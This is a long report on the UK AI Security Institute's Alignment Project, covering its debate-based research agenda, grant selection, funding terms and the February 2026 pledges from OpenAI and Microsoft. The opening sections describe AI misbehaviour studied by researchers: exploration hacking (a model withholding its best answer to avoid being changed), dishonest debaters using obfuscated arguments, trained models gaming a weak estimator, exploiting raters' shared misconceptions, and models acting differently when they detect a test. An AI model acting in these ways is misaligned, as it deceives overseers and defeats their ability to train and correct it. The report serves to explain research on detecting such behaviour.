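The cognitive science questions are about the people whose judgements train the models. If 101 raters are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all share a misconception, adding raters doesn't help, and training teaches the model to exploit the misconception. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* asks, among other things, whether giving more weight to confident raters would improve alignment. It might, since people often have some idea of when they are guessing, but it could make alignment worse on questions where the people who are wrong are the most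 confident.

Irving worries, for example, about using AI to automate safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, so a model could avoid being changed by never giving its best answer. Researchers call this exploration hacking. In a debate, a model might know a good counterargument and not use it, so that a false claim stands. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* asks how to detect this and suggests freezing one debater while continuing to train the other to beat it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it was probably not holding back, since a stronger opponent found little to exploit. The test is weaker if the opponent is a copy of the same model, because the copy might hold back too.

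Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare methods, are also scarce for problems of this kind. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes methods that train a model to be honest from those that detect its false statements when it is in use. A benchmark for one purpose may not work well for the other. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks for a set of debate questions on which a dishonest system could succeed with obfuscated arguments. Such a set is hard to build because the researchers must know the right answers, yet the flaw in each dishonest argument must be hidden well enough that even a capable honest system can't find it.

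The remaining areas were information theory and cryptography, probabilistic methods, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and methods for further training models and drawing out their abilities.

### How much the theorems can guarantee

AISI asked for so much theory because it argues that high-assurance alignment needs formal guarantees as well as observations. Training searches over very many attempts for whatever earns the most reward. An experiment shows how a method coped with the behaviour that came up, but further training or a more capable model may find exceptions, as the boat-racing program did. A theorem can cover every strategy of a certain kind, including those nobody has thought of. For example, the limit on a dishonest prover's payoff applies to whatever argument the prover invents, provided the estimator plays well enough.

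The history of debate offers some support for this view. The 2018 theorem gave honest debaters unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano's experiments with people showed why that mattered, which gave later papers a precise problem to work on. Without the theory, the experiments might have looked like a collection of debating tricks, each needing its own rule. But the history supports experiments at least as strongly, since theorists might have kept assuming that debaters could refute anything if nobody had run the trials.

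The case against a theory-heavy agenda is that a theorem protects nobody unless real neural networks meet its assumptions. AISI has been fairly open about these assumptions. Its paper *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* states that debate needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, sufficient exploration, good human input and continued training during use. Even then, the paper's argument covers only settings where individual mistakes are not very harmful. The agenda lists most of these conditions as unsolved problems.

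The proof for prover-estimator debate has a further gap. It shows that a good estimator exists by constructing one in steps, each of which uses the true answers to the questions. If people had those answers, they wouldn't need the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run this procedure in practice. The theorem establishes that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not that ordinary training would find it.

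*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train a prover and an estimator to debate. The researchers used two copies of a small open model with about a billion parameters, one in each role. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long reading passages, and larger commercial models judged the final subclaims. Over up to 100 rounds of training, the researchers adjusted the estimator to match those judgements and periodically rewarded the prover for exposing errors in the estimates. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed little information, and did not learn to argue truthfully.

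Guan and Hou conclude that the failure comes from a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what models can learn in training, and not only from the models' size. Results from a billion-parameter model are weak evidence for that conclusion. The theorem assumes a prover that knows the answers to its own subclaims, but these models were so limited that the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability even before training. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator directly on the judges' answers instead of the protocol's payoffs. Still, the learning theory questions raise the possibility of this sort of failure, and a proof about equilibria gives no reason to expect that larger models will avoid it.

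Better experiments may be expensive. AISI noted in its agenda that researchers had struggled to show benefits from debates longer than the minimum of two turns, even with frontier models. It asked for test settings in which small models would behave enough like large ones to be informative, because otherwise most universities could not do the work.

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael disagreed with the idea that a truthful model would solve alignment because people could simply ask it what they ought to do. A debate that reliably settles factual questions may still fail on questions of value, where it is less clear what the right answer is or whether a judge would recognise it.

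On the evidence so far, the theorems are more useful for deciding what to measure than for certifying a system. For example, researchers can test stability by changing the answers to a few subclaims and seeing how often the conclusion changes. AISI asked for such experiments with both people and models. If the conclusions of ordinary scientific or engineering arguments often change in these tests, the prover-estimator theorem will apply to few of the questions that matter.

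## From 800 applications to 60 grants, September 2025 to February 2026

Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries sent the Alignment Project over 800 applications by the deadline of 10 September 2025. AISI shortlisted 101 of them, and 60 received grants. Most applicants therefore submitted only a short form, which AISI planned to assess within a week.

### The expression of interest

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked applicants to begin with an eligibility statement confirming that their organisation was an academic institution, a registered nonprofit or a company, that they had authority to apply on its behalf, and that they would supply whatever the funders needed for background checks. AISI then looked at each organisation's registration and finances, and could drop an application that showed signs of fraud or financial trouble.

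The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the organisation for the length of the grant. This kept most PhD students from leading a project, though they could join one. Researchers without an employer could also apply, and AISI said it would usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the money.

Applicants next submitted an expression of interest, with up to 500 words for a problem statement, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. They also named their collaborators and linked to up to five relevant pieces of earlier work. AISI suggested that the problem statement explain the problem, why it mattered to the fund, how the applicant would solve it and what was new about the approach.

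A form this short takes little time to fill in, which matters for a fund trying to attract mathematicians and economists who have never worked on alignment and might not spend weeks on a speculative application. It also makes a large number of applications more likely, which means more work for reviewers.

### Five criteria and one week

AISI sent the eligible applications to its Research Sponsors, the researchers who would later help shortlisted applicants. The sponsors judged each application by five criteria.

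| Criterion | What applicants had to show |
|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem whose solution would advance the fund's research priorities |
| Feasibility | Clear objectives and methods, a realistic budget and timetable, and plans for dealing with risks |
| Innovation | A new approach that went beyond incremental improvements to existing work |
| Actionability | Tangible outputs and a route by which other people would come to use them |
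| Team capability | Relevant expertise, clear roles and a reasonable budget |

The UK AI Security Institute told applicants that a successful proposal had to pass all five, so an original idea could not make up for an unconvincing plan. Asking for more money did not count against an applicant who could justify it.

Some of the criteria are in tension. The more unusual an approach to alignment is, the less evidence there can be that it will work. Actionability is hard for theorists to show, since a proof in complexity theory may have no practical use for years. AISI said it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term results. The winners include mathematicians and economists, so the criterion evidently didn't exclude theorists, though it may have pushed them to promise more practical results than they otherwise would have.

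The requirement for a capable team also made the fund less open than its invitation suggested. AISI welcomed people who were "just beginning to explore" alignment, but told career changers that approval was less likely without evidence that they had successfully delivered relevant work. An established economist with no alignment experience probably had a much better chance than someone new to research.

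AISI scheduled the first results for 17 September, one week after the deadline. Reading 800 applications for 15 minutes each takes 200 hours, or a week's work for five people. If two people each spent half an hour on every application, the total would be 800 hours, or a week's work for 20 people. AISI could have managed either, especially if it started reading before the deadline, but it set the timetable before it knew how many people would apply. It has not published the date when applicants actually heard back.

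A week is probably enough to find proposals that are clearly irrelevant or badly planned, but it is less adequate for choosing between the hundredth-best proposal and the hundred-and-tenth, particularly when one is about learning theory and the other is about how people judge arguments. Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback, so they could not tell whether they had narrowly missed the shortlist or misunderstood the fund's aims.

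### Four weeks with a Research Sponsor

AISI assigned each shortlisted applicant a Sponsor based on the proposal's subject. Under the timetable, applicants had four weeks, until 15 October, to produce a full application, which AISI expected to take about three weeks. It included an updated version of the original form, a project plan and a detailed budget. Sponsors could comment on the scope, methods and risks, and they checked the full application before the applicant submitted it.

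This help probably mattered most to people from other fields. An economist might propose an incentive scheme that depends on an AI system caring about future payments. A Sponsor could point out that nobody knows how to test this in current models, and the economist would then have a few weeks to change the proposal.

A panel that excluded the Sponsors reviewed the full applications and made recommendations, alongside any scoring by individual funders. A separate selection board made the final decisions. AISI kept Sponsors off the panel to avoid what it called "advocacy bias", since a Sponsor who had spent weeks improving a proposal would want it to succeed. Sponsors were also not allowed to tell applicants the outcome.

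This separation protected only the final stage. If there were 800 applications, the fund rejected 740, and about 700 of those, or 94%, were rejected before the independent panel saw them. AISI's own researchers therefore had most of the influence over what the fund turned down. AISI considered conflicts of interest from the start, but rules about conflicts do little about preferences that reviewers share. A team that had worked mainly on debate might underrate an approach that makes debate unnecessary, even if nobody had a personal stake in the result.

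There were good reasons to let the Sponsors choose anyway. They knew the research agenda and would have to work with whoever they picked, and few outside experts can judge whether a proposal in a field like information theory would help with alignment. Still, AISI could have asked some outsiders to read a sample of the rejected applications to see how often they disagreed with the Sponsors.

### The odds of success

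Overall, about 7.5% of applications succeeded. This was close to the success rate of AISI's earlier Systemic AI Safety Grants, though the two schemes arrived at their rates in different ways.

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82, about 27% of applications | 101, about 13% of applications |
| Funded | 20, about 24% of the shortlist | 60, about 59% of the shortlist |

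These percentages are slightly too high where they depend on the number of applications, because AISI gave only a minimum for each scheme.

In the earlier scheme, external reviewers chose the shortlist, and three out of four shortlisted applicants were then turned down. The Alignment Project was stricter at the start, so shortlisted applicants had a better than even chance of a grant. This saved a lot of work, as only 41 teams spent weeks on a full application without getting a grant. But it also meant that more depended on AISI's quick reading of a 1,200-word form.

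The UK government counted projects from 8 countries among the 60. Applications had come from 42, so at least 34 countries had applicants but no winners. Neither AISI nor the government published the number of applications from each country. The winners may be concentrated in a few countries because most applications came from Britain and the United States, or because reviewers favoured institutions they knew. Some of the money was also restricted by country, such as CIFAR's grants for Canadian researchers.

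### The average grant

If all £27 million went to these 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000. The UK AI Security Institute now writes on the fund's website that the first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects, which supports this reading. In February, however, the government described the £27 million as money that the fund would make available and mentioned a second round in the same announcement, so it may have meant to keep some for later.

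If the £27 million includes £5 million in AWS credits, the average without them would be about £367,000.

The grants also varied widely in size. The two researchers at Amii received only about £90,000 each. At the other end of the scale, the ELLIS Institute (2026), an AI research centre in Tübingen, Germany, announced a grant that would pay five full-time researchers for two years. It did not publish the amount, but even £450,000 would come to only £45,000 per researcher per year, including any overheads and travel. That might pay for PhD students and some postdoctoral researchers, but it would not compete with salaries at a frontier lab.

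### When applicants heard

AISI had planned to tell applicants its decisions between 5 and 19 November 2025. Winners would then have two weeks to sign an agreement and about two more weeks to start work, so the last projects would have begun in mid-December. The public announcement came on 19 February 2026, three months after the last planned decision date.

The ELLIS Institute published news of its grant on 10 February, nine days before the government described the first grants as awarded "today". The decision may have been made weeks earlier, because a university can wait that long before publicising a grant.

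AISI may have told the winners on time and delayed the public announcement until the AI Impact Summit in India, where ministers could present the grants together with the new backers. Or the decisions may have been late. DSIT's standard grant agreement makes Treasury approval a condition of payment, and either getting that approval or arranging the extra £12 million could have delayed them. The ELLIS announcement is consistent with both explanations.

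The difference matters to a team that has to hire. A researcher who hears in November can advertise a job that starts in spring, while one who hears in February may not have anyone in place until summer. AISI had anticipated this problem and told applicants that they could include recruitment in their timelines, and that it would try to accommodate projects that could not start until March 2026.

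The ELLIS grant also shows that AISI had become more flexible about project length. The ELLIS Institute, which named DSIT as its funder, has a two-year grant, whereas AISI had recommended four to six months for such projects. This was a considerable improvement, because six months is barely enough to recruit a researcher, let alone finish a new piece of theory.

### What a university team could spend

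According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, the fund covered all eligible costs, including salaries, contractors, materials, minor equipment, software, computing and travel. A grant could pay a PhD student for work on the project, but not for a full four-year doctorate. It could not cover company set-up costs, long-term capital spending or lobbying.

An organisation could add 20% of its labour costs, without further paperwork, to cover overheads such as office rent and administration. A university spending £300,000 on salaries would receive another £60,000. If its real overheads were higher, it could submit its own calculation for AISI to review.

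The budget could not include a reserve for unexpected costs. This is a particular problem for foreign universities, because AISI set grants in pounds, using the exchange rate on the day of the application. If the pound then fell by 5% against the euro, a German team with £450,000 would be about £22,500 short. DSIT's agreement lets the department pay in a foreign currency and agree with the recipient on how to handle large gains or losses, but does not commit the department to making up the difference.

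The DSIT agreement is the most detailed public account of how payment worked, though it applied only to projects that the department funded itself. DSIT paid monthly in arrears, against milestones, as in AISI's Challenge Fund. If a project starts in January and spends £40,000 a month, the university pays January's bills and submits a claim by the tenth working day of February. DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim. Even if it approves the claim immediately, the money may not arrive until mid-March, by which time the university has spent about £100,000 of its own.

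A small nonprofit might need a loan to cover that, and would have to get DSIT's written consent before borrowing in connection with the grant. AISI offered one advance payment in exceptional cases.

Monthly milestones suit experiments better than mathematics. A team can plan to build a dataset by March and test three models by May, but it can't plan to prove a theorem by a given date. If DSIT considers progress unsatisfactory, it can suspend payments or demand money back, usually after giving the recipient a chance to improve. The Sponsor and applicant could avoid most of this risk by choosing milestones such as a written report on which proof strategies failed. The contract allows this, but DSIT makes the final judgement.

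Either side could also end the agreement with 30 working days' notice (about six weeks), whereas DSIT's usual terms give three months. DSIT could change the scope of the work or the size of the grant, and it would not pay for redundancies if it withdrew. A university that hired someone for two years therefore risked costs that the grant would not cover. The agreement would end if the lead researcher moved to another university. DSIT has little reason to cancel a project that is going well, but a cautious finance office might still offer shorter contracts, which would make good candidates harder to attract.

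### Ownership and publication

Grantees own whatever they invent with the money, but the standard agreement gives DSIT a free, permanent and worldwide licence to use the results to support other projects. The licence is non-exclusive, so grantees can still license their inventions to others. DSIT can pass its rights on.

For example, a university team might write software that detects when a model recognises a test. The university would own the software and could sell licences for it. DSIT could give the same software to another research group, or probably to a frontier lab, without paying the university. The limits of this right are unclear because the licence is for "supporting other projects", but the contract defines use so broadly that it includes selling anyone products based on the results.

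This makes it hard to build a business on exclusive control of a funded invention. But it is good for alignment, because a method for making models safer does little until the companies that build those models adopt it. Most academics would probably lose very little, since they want other people to use their work.

Publication rights matter more to them, but AISI gave applicants less certainty about those rights. Limits on publication varied by project and funder, so AISI advised applicants to check before releasing results. A young researcher whose next job depends on published papers might want to know this before applying. AISI also warned that the funding agreement was usually not negotiable.

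DSIT's contract is fairly permissive about publication. It has no general requirement for the department to approve papers, and it allows grant money to be spent on publishing results. Researchers must acknowledge DSIT's support and get its consent before disclosing its confidential information. There is some ambiguity because the contract defines confidential information to include anything either side develops during the project. But the duty of secrecy covers only information that belongs to DSIT, and grantees own their results. A dispute seems most likely over ideas that a Sponsor contributed.

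The ELLIS team's plans suggest that DSIT did not impose tight limits in that case. The team is studying models that behave differently when they detect a test, and it intends to release its benchmarks, its code and its recipes for training such models.

### What start-ups could get

AISI steered companies towards venture capital instead of grants. Venture capital investors receive a share of the company, so one who puts £500,000 into a start-up worth £4.5 million beforehand would own 10% of it. The money usually arrives before the company spends it, so a start-up would avoid the long wait for reimbursement. It could also spend the money on product development, which a DSIT grant could not support because the contract requires funded work to be non-commercial.

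The founders give up part of their company in exchange, and their investors need it to become more valuable. That suits a company selling tools to monitor AI systems, which may find customers quickly, much better than a small group of theorists, since a theorem about debate is hard to sell even if it turns out to be important. Theorists would usually do better to form a nonprofit or join a university and apply for a grant.

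Investment could also make it harder to share results. AISI told applicants that venture-backed projects might face extra restrictions on commercial or sensitive information. For example, a company that found a serious weakness in a rival's safety method might have a financial reason to withhold the details, while a university team would have good reason to publish them.

By the August 2025 webinar for applicants, AISI had not said when companies would receive investment offers. Its February announcement covered the grants and the new backers but no investments, so it is unclear whether any start-up raised money through the round.

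## OpenAI and Microsoft join in February 2026

OpenAI announced its $7.5 million pledge on Thursday, 19 February 2026. *OpenAI gives $7.5m to UK's global Alignment Project for AI safety* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, had summarised the statement by 18:03 GMT. The British government published its press release the same day, but worded it for Friday 20 February, the last day of the AI Impact Summit in India. The release presented the news as an announcement by David Lammy, the Deputy Prime Minister, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister.

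Some of the press coverage was slightly inaccurate. UKTN's *OpenAI and Microsoft pledge millions to fund UK's AI Security Institute* suggested that the companies were funding AISI itself, but OpenAI wrote that its money would co-fund research projects. MLex reported that OpenAI called the fund the largest of its kind, whereas OpenAI said its contribution helped make the fund one of the largest for independent alignment research.

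The summit was the fourth in a series of international meetings on AI that Britain started at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by Seoul and Paris. Britain had launched AISI around the first meeting and announced the institute's Systemic AI Safety Grants at the second. The government did not explain why it chose New Delhi for this announcement. One likely reason is that the fund was still looking for partners, and many of the governments and companies it might approach were at the summit.

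In December, Narayan had told Parliament that the fund was a response to a possible loss of control over AI. In February he returned to the argument about trust, calling trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption". The government added that progress on alignment would support the use of AI to shorten medical scan times and create jobs, though it warned that powerful models could become difficult to control. In the same release, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said that alignment had to keep pace as systems became more capable and autonomous, and that this required independent teams testing different assumptions.

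### The new £12 million

The fund had £15 million at its launch and gained £12 million in February, according to AISI. OpenAI's £5.6 million was about 47% of the new money and 21% of the £27 million total. That leaves about £6.4 million from Microsoft and others.

AISI named six new members of the coalition. Counting AISI itself, the number of backers rose from 10 to 16.

| New member | What it is | Amount made public |
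|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier lab | $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing company | None |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Government body, part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Charitable fund that pools money from several donors | None |
| Sympatico Ventures | Not described in the announcements | None |
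| Renaissance Philanthropy | American nonprofit that runs programmes for donors | None |

The £6.4 million is approximate because the fund's totals were minimums. If the launch total was £15.9 million, as the Canadian government reported, and the new total was exactly £27 million, only £11.1 million was new and OpenAI supplied about half of it. Some of the rest may have come from founding backers who increased their contributions. AISI announced the new partners and the additional money together, but gave a specific sum only for OpenAI.

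OpenAI pledged its money in dollars, but AISI set its grants in pounds. The company's conversion implies a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. If the pound rose by 5% before the money arrived, the pledge would be worth about £270,000 less, more than half the average grant. Neither OpenAI nor AISI has said who would cover the loss.

Australia joined before its institute was fully running. Three months later, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) described the institute as "currently being established", so the department probably made the commitment on the institute's behalf. The memorandum, signed with Britain, covers sharing information about AI risks and good practice in testing AI systems.

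The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund aims to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI and to move quickly when an opportunity comes up. It has raised more than $30 million and committed more than 150 grants, according to *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, a page on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects. If $30 million were divided among 150 grants, the average would be $200,000. The 46 projects it has supported through Manifund received about $100,000 each. A £1 million contribution to the Alignment Project would be roughly 7 to 13 times these averages, so the fund probably supplied a fairly small part of the £6.4 million, unless it made an exception.

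The fund is also connected to Schmidt Sciences, one of the founding backers. The fund's manager, JueYan Zhang, is listed as a member of the AI team in Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*. The fund's money comes from several donors, and this connection doesn't mean that Schmidt Sciences provides it. But the 16 names probably represent somewhat fewer than 16 separate groups of decision-makers, especially since the list includes both the Canadian institute and CIFAR, which runs that institute's research programme.

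### Microsoft's undisclosed contribution

The government said that OpenAI and Microsoft had both pledged "new funding", but it gave a figure only for OpenAI. National Technology News' *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's AI alignment coalition* reported that Microsoft's contribution was undisclosed. UKTN's headline said the two companies had pledged "millions", which OpenAI's pledge alone would justify, but the article gave no separate amount for Microsoft.

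Based on AISI's figures, Microsoft contributed at most £6.4 million, which assumes it supplied the entire remainder. The public figures give no useful lower limit.

It is also unclear whether Microsoft gave cash. It has a large cloud business, Azure, and could easily have given computing credits, as Amazon did. The "funding" totals that governments announce for such partnerships can include a lot of help in kind. For example, in October 2026 Britain announced £100 million for an AI biosecurity laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic contributed up to £200 million. Stan (2026) reported in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share consisted of credits and access to their models.

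Researchers can't pay salaries with computing credits, as they could with cash. Credits also cost the company less than their face value, which is the price it would charge a customer for the same computing time.

Microsoft seems to have said little about the pledge. The government's release quoted Glaese from OpenAI but nobody from Microsoft. Later in the year, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* described a collaboration agreement with AISI that included research on cybersecurity and the reliability of AI agents. It also listed grants and other support for outside researchers, including 12 projects on AI agents, unrestricted funding for 18 university laboratories and a contribution to laboratory research on biological risks. The report does not mention the Alignment Project in its sections on government partnerships or outside research.

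The omission is strange because some of the gifts Microsoft did list were small. One of the 18 laboratories, the Alignment Research Group at New York University, received $25,000, according to NYU (2026). If every laboratory received the same, the programme cost $450,000, or about £336,000, which is less than one average grant from the Alignment Project. Microsoft's pledge may have been modest, it may have taken a form that staff did not think of as research funding, or the people who compiled the report may have overlooked it. The omission is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

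### Renaissance Philanthropy and the OpenAI grant

Tom Kalil launched Renaissance Philanthropy in May 2024. He had worked for Presidents Clinton and Obama, and then as Chief Innovation Officer of Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Former Clinton and Obama Science Staffer Launches New Philanthropic Organization* (2024), the organisation would help wealthy people and foundations design, launch and run science and technology programmes.

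Renaissance Philanthropy typically runs funds with a fixed lifetime and a defined goal, in which a specialist directs money to promising teams. Tech.eu's *Renaissance Philanthropy reshapes science funding with a new model for innovation* (2026) gives AI for mathematics and literacy teaching as example subjects. The organisation mobilised more than $533 million in its first two years. According to Renaissance Philanthropy (2026), it raised $268 million of this for its own programmes and "unlocked" the other $265 million for other organisations.

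The OpenAI grant didn't need a specialist to find projects, because AISI had already written a research agenda, recruited reviewers and assessed the proposals. OpenAI said only that Renaissance Philanthropy was "supporting the grant's administration". An organisation in this role would ordinarily receive the donor's money, check that each recipient can legally accept it, sign agreements, make payments and report on the spending. Neither OpenAI nor AISI has said which of these tasks Renaissance Philanthropy took on, or whether it charged a fee. A 5% fee, for example, would be about £280,000.

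Without an intermediary, OpenAI would have to arrange payments to universities in several countries or give the money to a British government department to distribute. An intermediary also means that researchers don't need a contract with OpenAI. Renaissance Philanthropy had relevant experience. It says its team helped design two $60 million partnerships with the British government, including one to expand UK Biobank, a large collection of health data for research.

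The arrangement may have affected researchers' grant terms, which varied by funder, but no public document shows whether it did. If Renaissance Philanthropy paid some grantees directly, their contracts may not have included DSIT's rules on monthly payment in arrears, termination and licensing. If it passed the money to DSIT, those rules probably applied.

AISI also lists Renaissance Philanthropy as a separate coalition member. It may have contributed its own money, or it may be listed because of its work on OpenAI's grant, in which case one fewer organisation contributed to the unexplained £6.4 million.

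### What OpenAI's money bought

AISI had more good proposals than it could fund. OpenAI said that its grant would increase the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the Alignment Project could support in its current round, without creating a new programme or selection process.

OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects at the average grant of £450,000. If the £27 million included Amazon's £5 million in credits, the average cash grant was closer to £367,000, and OpenAI's money would pay for about 15. Grants varied so much in size that the actual number could be well outside this range. For example, the money would cover only five projects at £1 million each.

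The full £12 million of new money would pay for about 27 projects of average cost. On that basis, the launch money alone would have supported about 33 of the 101 shortlisted proposals, and the new pledges helped raise that number to 60. This probably overstates the difference somewhat, because with less money AISI could have offered smaller grants or looked for another donor.

The 12 projects that OpenAI made possible may differ from the ones its money paid for. Suppose AISI had ranked all the proposals in a single list and could afford the first 48 without OpenAI's money. OpenAI's money might then go to the third-ranked proposal, which would have been funded anyway, and free up other money for the 55th. The projects that owed their grants to OpenAI would be those ranked 49 to 60. They would have scored a little lower than the others, but reviewers can't reliably distinguish between proposals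 this close together, so some may turn out to be among the best. In practice the backers had separate budgets and criteria, which makes the effect of any one pledge even harder to trace.

OpenAI's description also helps explain how the fund spent its £27 million. If OpenAI's whole contribution went to the current round, none of it remained for the second round that the government had promised for the summer. This is consistent with a change on the fund's website, where the UK AI Security Institute described the Alignment Project in June 2026 as "a global fund of over £27 million", but by August had written that over £27 million had gone to "over 60 projects" in the first round.

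In their February announcements, AISI gave the number of projects as 60, and the government wrote "some 60" in one place. AISI has not explained the later "over 60". It may have added a few projects after February, or the new wording may just be looser.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI based its case on a division of labour between frontier labs and everyone else. It said that much of its alignment work went into methods that should keep improving as models become more capable. It also relies on what it calls iterative deployment, releasing somewhat more capable systems step by step while strengthening safeguards. The company learns from each release which problems come up in practice and which remedies work.

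This approach produces good evidence about systems similar to those already in use. It is less informative about systems that are built very differently or are so much more capable that existing remedies stop working. OpenAI acknowledged that progress toward artificial general intelligence might depend on breakthroughs that "change the shape of the alignment problem". It therefore wanted to support research that would still matter in that case, especially "uncorrelated" projects, which do not all fail for the same reason.

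A group of projects is more likely to produce at least one success if their chances of success are independent. Suppose ten projects each have a 10% chance. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being true, that probability is only 10%. Putting ten more people on a lab's main method is closer to the shared-assumption case, while ten grants to people in different disciplines should be closer to the independent one.

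However, the Alignment Project's grants are not fully independent of one another, because AISI's researchers wrote the agenda and chose the shortlist. A flaw in their view of the problem could affect many projects at once. But OpenAI's view is unlikely to have exactly the same flaw, so the grants are still useful as insurance against OpenAI's main methods failing.

The disciplines OpenAI picked out, including complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, support its argument about comparative advantage because universities employ many more researchers in these fields than AI companies do.

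OpenAI said it chose AISI because the institute had experience running grant programmes, a government mandate focused on serious AI risks, and a large pool of proposals that experts had already reviewed. OpenAI therefore did not have to advertise a competition or read 800 applications. It could also be fairly confident that the money would reach researchers soon, since they had submitted their plans months before.

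These are good reasons for a frontier lab to fund outsiders, but they don't explain why OpenAI chose to give $7.5 million. The sum was large for the field, equal to more than 60% of the roughly $12 million that Transformer estimated Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. But OpenAI gave more than five times as much, $40.5 million, in unrestricted grants to nonprofits through a separate programme covered by The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

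### Earlier grants to outside researchers

OpenAI had funded outside alignment research before. In December 2023 it announced the Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme partly funded by Eric Schmidt. The programme offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to university laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers studying how to align AI systems more capable than people. It took its name from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company dissolved in May 2024.

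The whole Fast Grants programme was somewhat larger than OpenAI's pledge to the Alignment Project, though Schmidt provided part of the money. The main difference is who selected the projects. OpenAI ran the Fast Grants competition itself, so its researchers' ideas about promising work directly affected who received money. For the Alignment Project, it accepted a list that AISI and the fund's reviewers had drawn up.

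OpenAI and Microsoft had also both paid into an earlier fund for independent research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that they founded with Anthropic and Google, supports research on safety risks and on outside testing of frontier models. The forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists all four companies as contributors, along with several philanthropies, including Schmidt Sciences. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a group of 11 projects that received more than $5 million in total, an average of at least $455,000 (about £340,000) each. This is somewhat below the Alignment Project's average.

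That fund covered a wider range of dangers than the Alignment Project. One of the 11 grants, on a similar subject to the Project's, went to Apollo Research for monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. Another went to the California Institute of Technology for using AI to detect biological threats.

The AI Safety Fund also began with an outside administrator, the Meridian Institute. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. So an association of AI companies now manages a fund for independent research that its own members helped pay for. If Renaissance Philanthropy withdrew from the Alignment Project, AISI would still oversee the grants, but OpenAI and AISI have not said who would take over the payments.

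## Whether company money leaves the research independent

OpenAI's grant may fund research that exposes weaknesses in OpenAI's own safety methods. Researchers' freedom to do that work depends on who chooses the projects, who controls publication, and how much the field relies on the companies it studies. OpenAI has given a public assurance only about the choice of projects, which is probably the smallest of the three risks to independence.

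### Who chooses the projects

A company might pay for work that suits it and pass over work that could embarrass it. This was possible under the rules of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which told applicants that each funder could review and score proposals by its own criteria. But OpenAI wrote in February that its funding did not "influence the existing process" and would go to proposals AISI had already vetted.

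Funders were allowed to score proposals but did not have to. AISI had planned to make its final decisions by November 2025, three months before OpenAI announced its pledge. Neither side has said when their talks began, so OpenAI could have seen proposals before the announcement, though nothing suggests that it did.

Knowing that projects were "already vetted" does not show that OpenAI had no influence over which ones were funded. At the average grant size, the launch money would have covered about 33 projects and OpenAI's money about 12 more. If AISI's panel had judged 80 proposals good enough to fund, the launch money would have left 47 without grants. If AISI then gave OpenAI's money to the next 12 proposals in its own ranking, OpenAI had no influence. If OpenAI picked its favourite 12 from the 47, AISI would still have vetted them all, but OpenAI would have decided which projects made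 up a fifth of the round. OpenAI's statement, read naturally, rules this out. It would still allow OpenAI to choose which of the 60 winners its money went to, which would affect the accounts but not the research. Without the grant agreement, outsiders have only OpenAI's statement to rely on.

The scoring rule matters more for Anthropic and Amazon, which backed the fund from the start and could have used the rule throughout the first round. AISI hasn't said which funders used it. The rule also has innocent uses, since CIFAR funds only Canadian research and a venture capital fund can hardly buy shares in a start-up on someone else's judgement.

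Donors can also influence a fund without scoring applications. AISI set the first round's topics long before OpenAI joined, and researchers applied without knowing that OpenAI would contribute. Applicants in a later round would know, and someone planning to expose faults in OpenAI's models might tone down the proposal or look for money elsewhere, even if nobody at OpenAI wanted that.

### The advisers' other roles

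UK AISI lists seven expert advisers on the fund's website, and at least three have ties to organisations with an interest in its work. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted at the launch, but AISI lists only his post as head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Sydney Levine is listed as a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind, with "TBC" still beside the name. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants.

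Bengio's conflict is the most direct because his organisation received money. Kolter, an OpenAI director, has a less obvious conflict, since OpenAI gives to the fund and gets no grant from it. But a company director has duties to the company and might steer a research agenda away from questions that could hurt it. Kolter was already an adviser in July 2025, seven months before OpenAI's pledge, so OpenAI did not get the position in return for its money. Google DeepMind does not fund the project, but it competes with OpenAI and Anthropic and would be affected by research on frontier models.

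How much this matters depends on what the advisers decide. The UK government described the project as "guided by" the advisory board at the launch, but in February 2026 it wrote that the board led the project. AISI says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus. None of the steps AISI set out for applicants gave the advisers a vote, so "led by" was probably an exaggeration. However, AISI's guidance didn't name the members of the assessment panel or the selection board, so an adviser could have sat on either.

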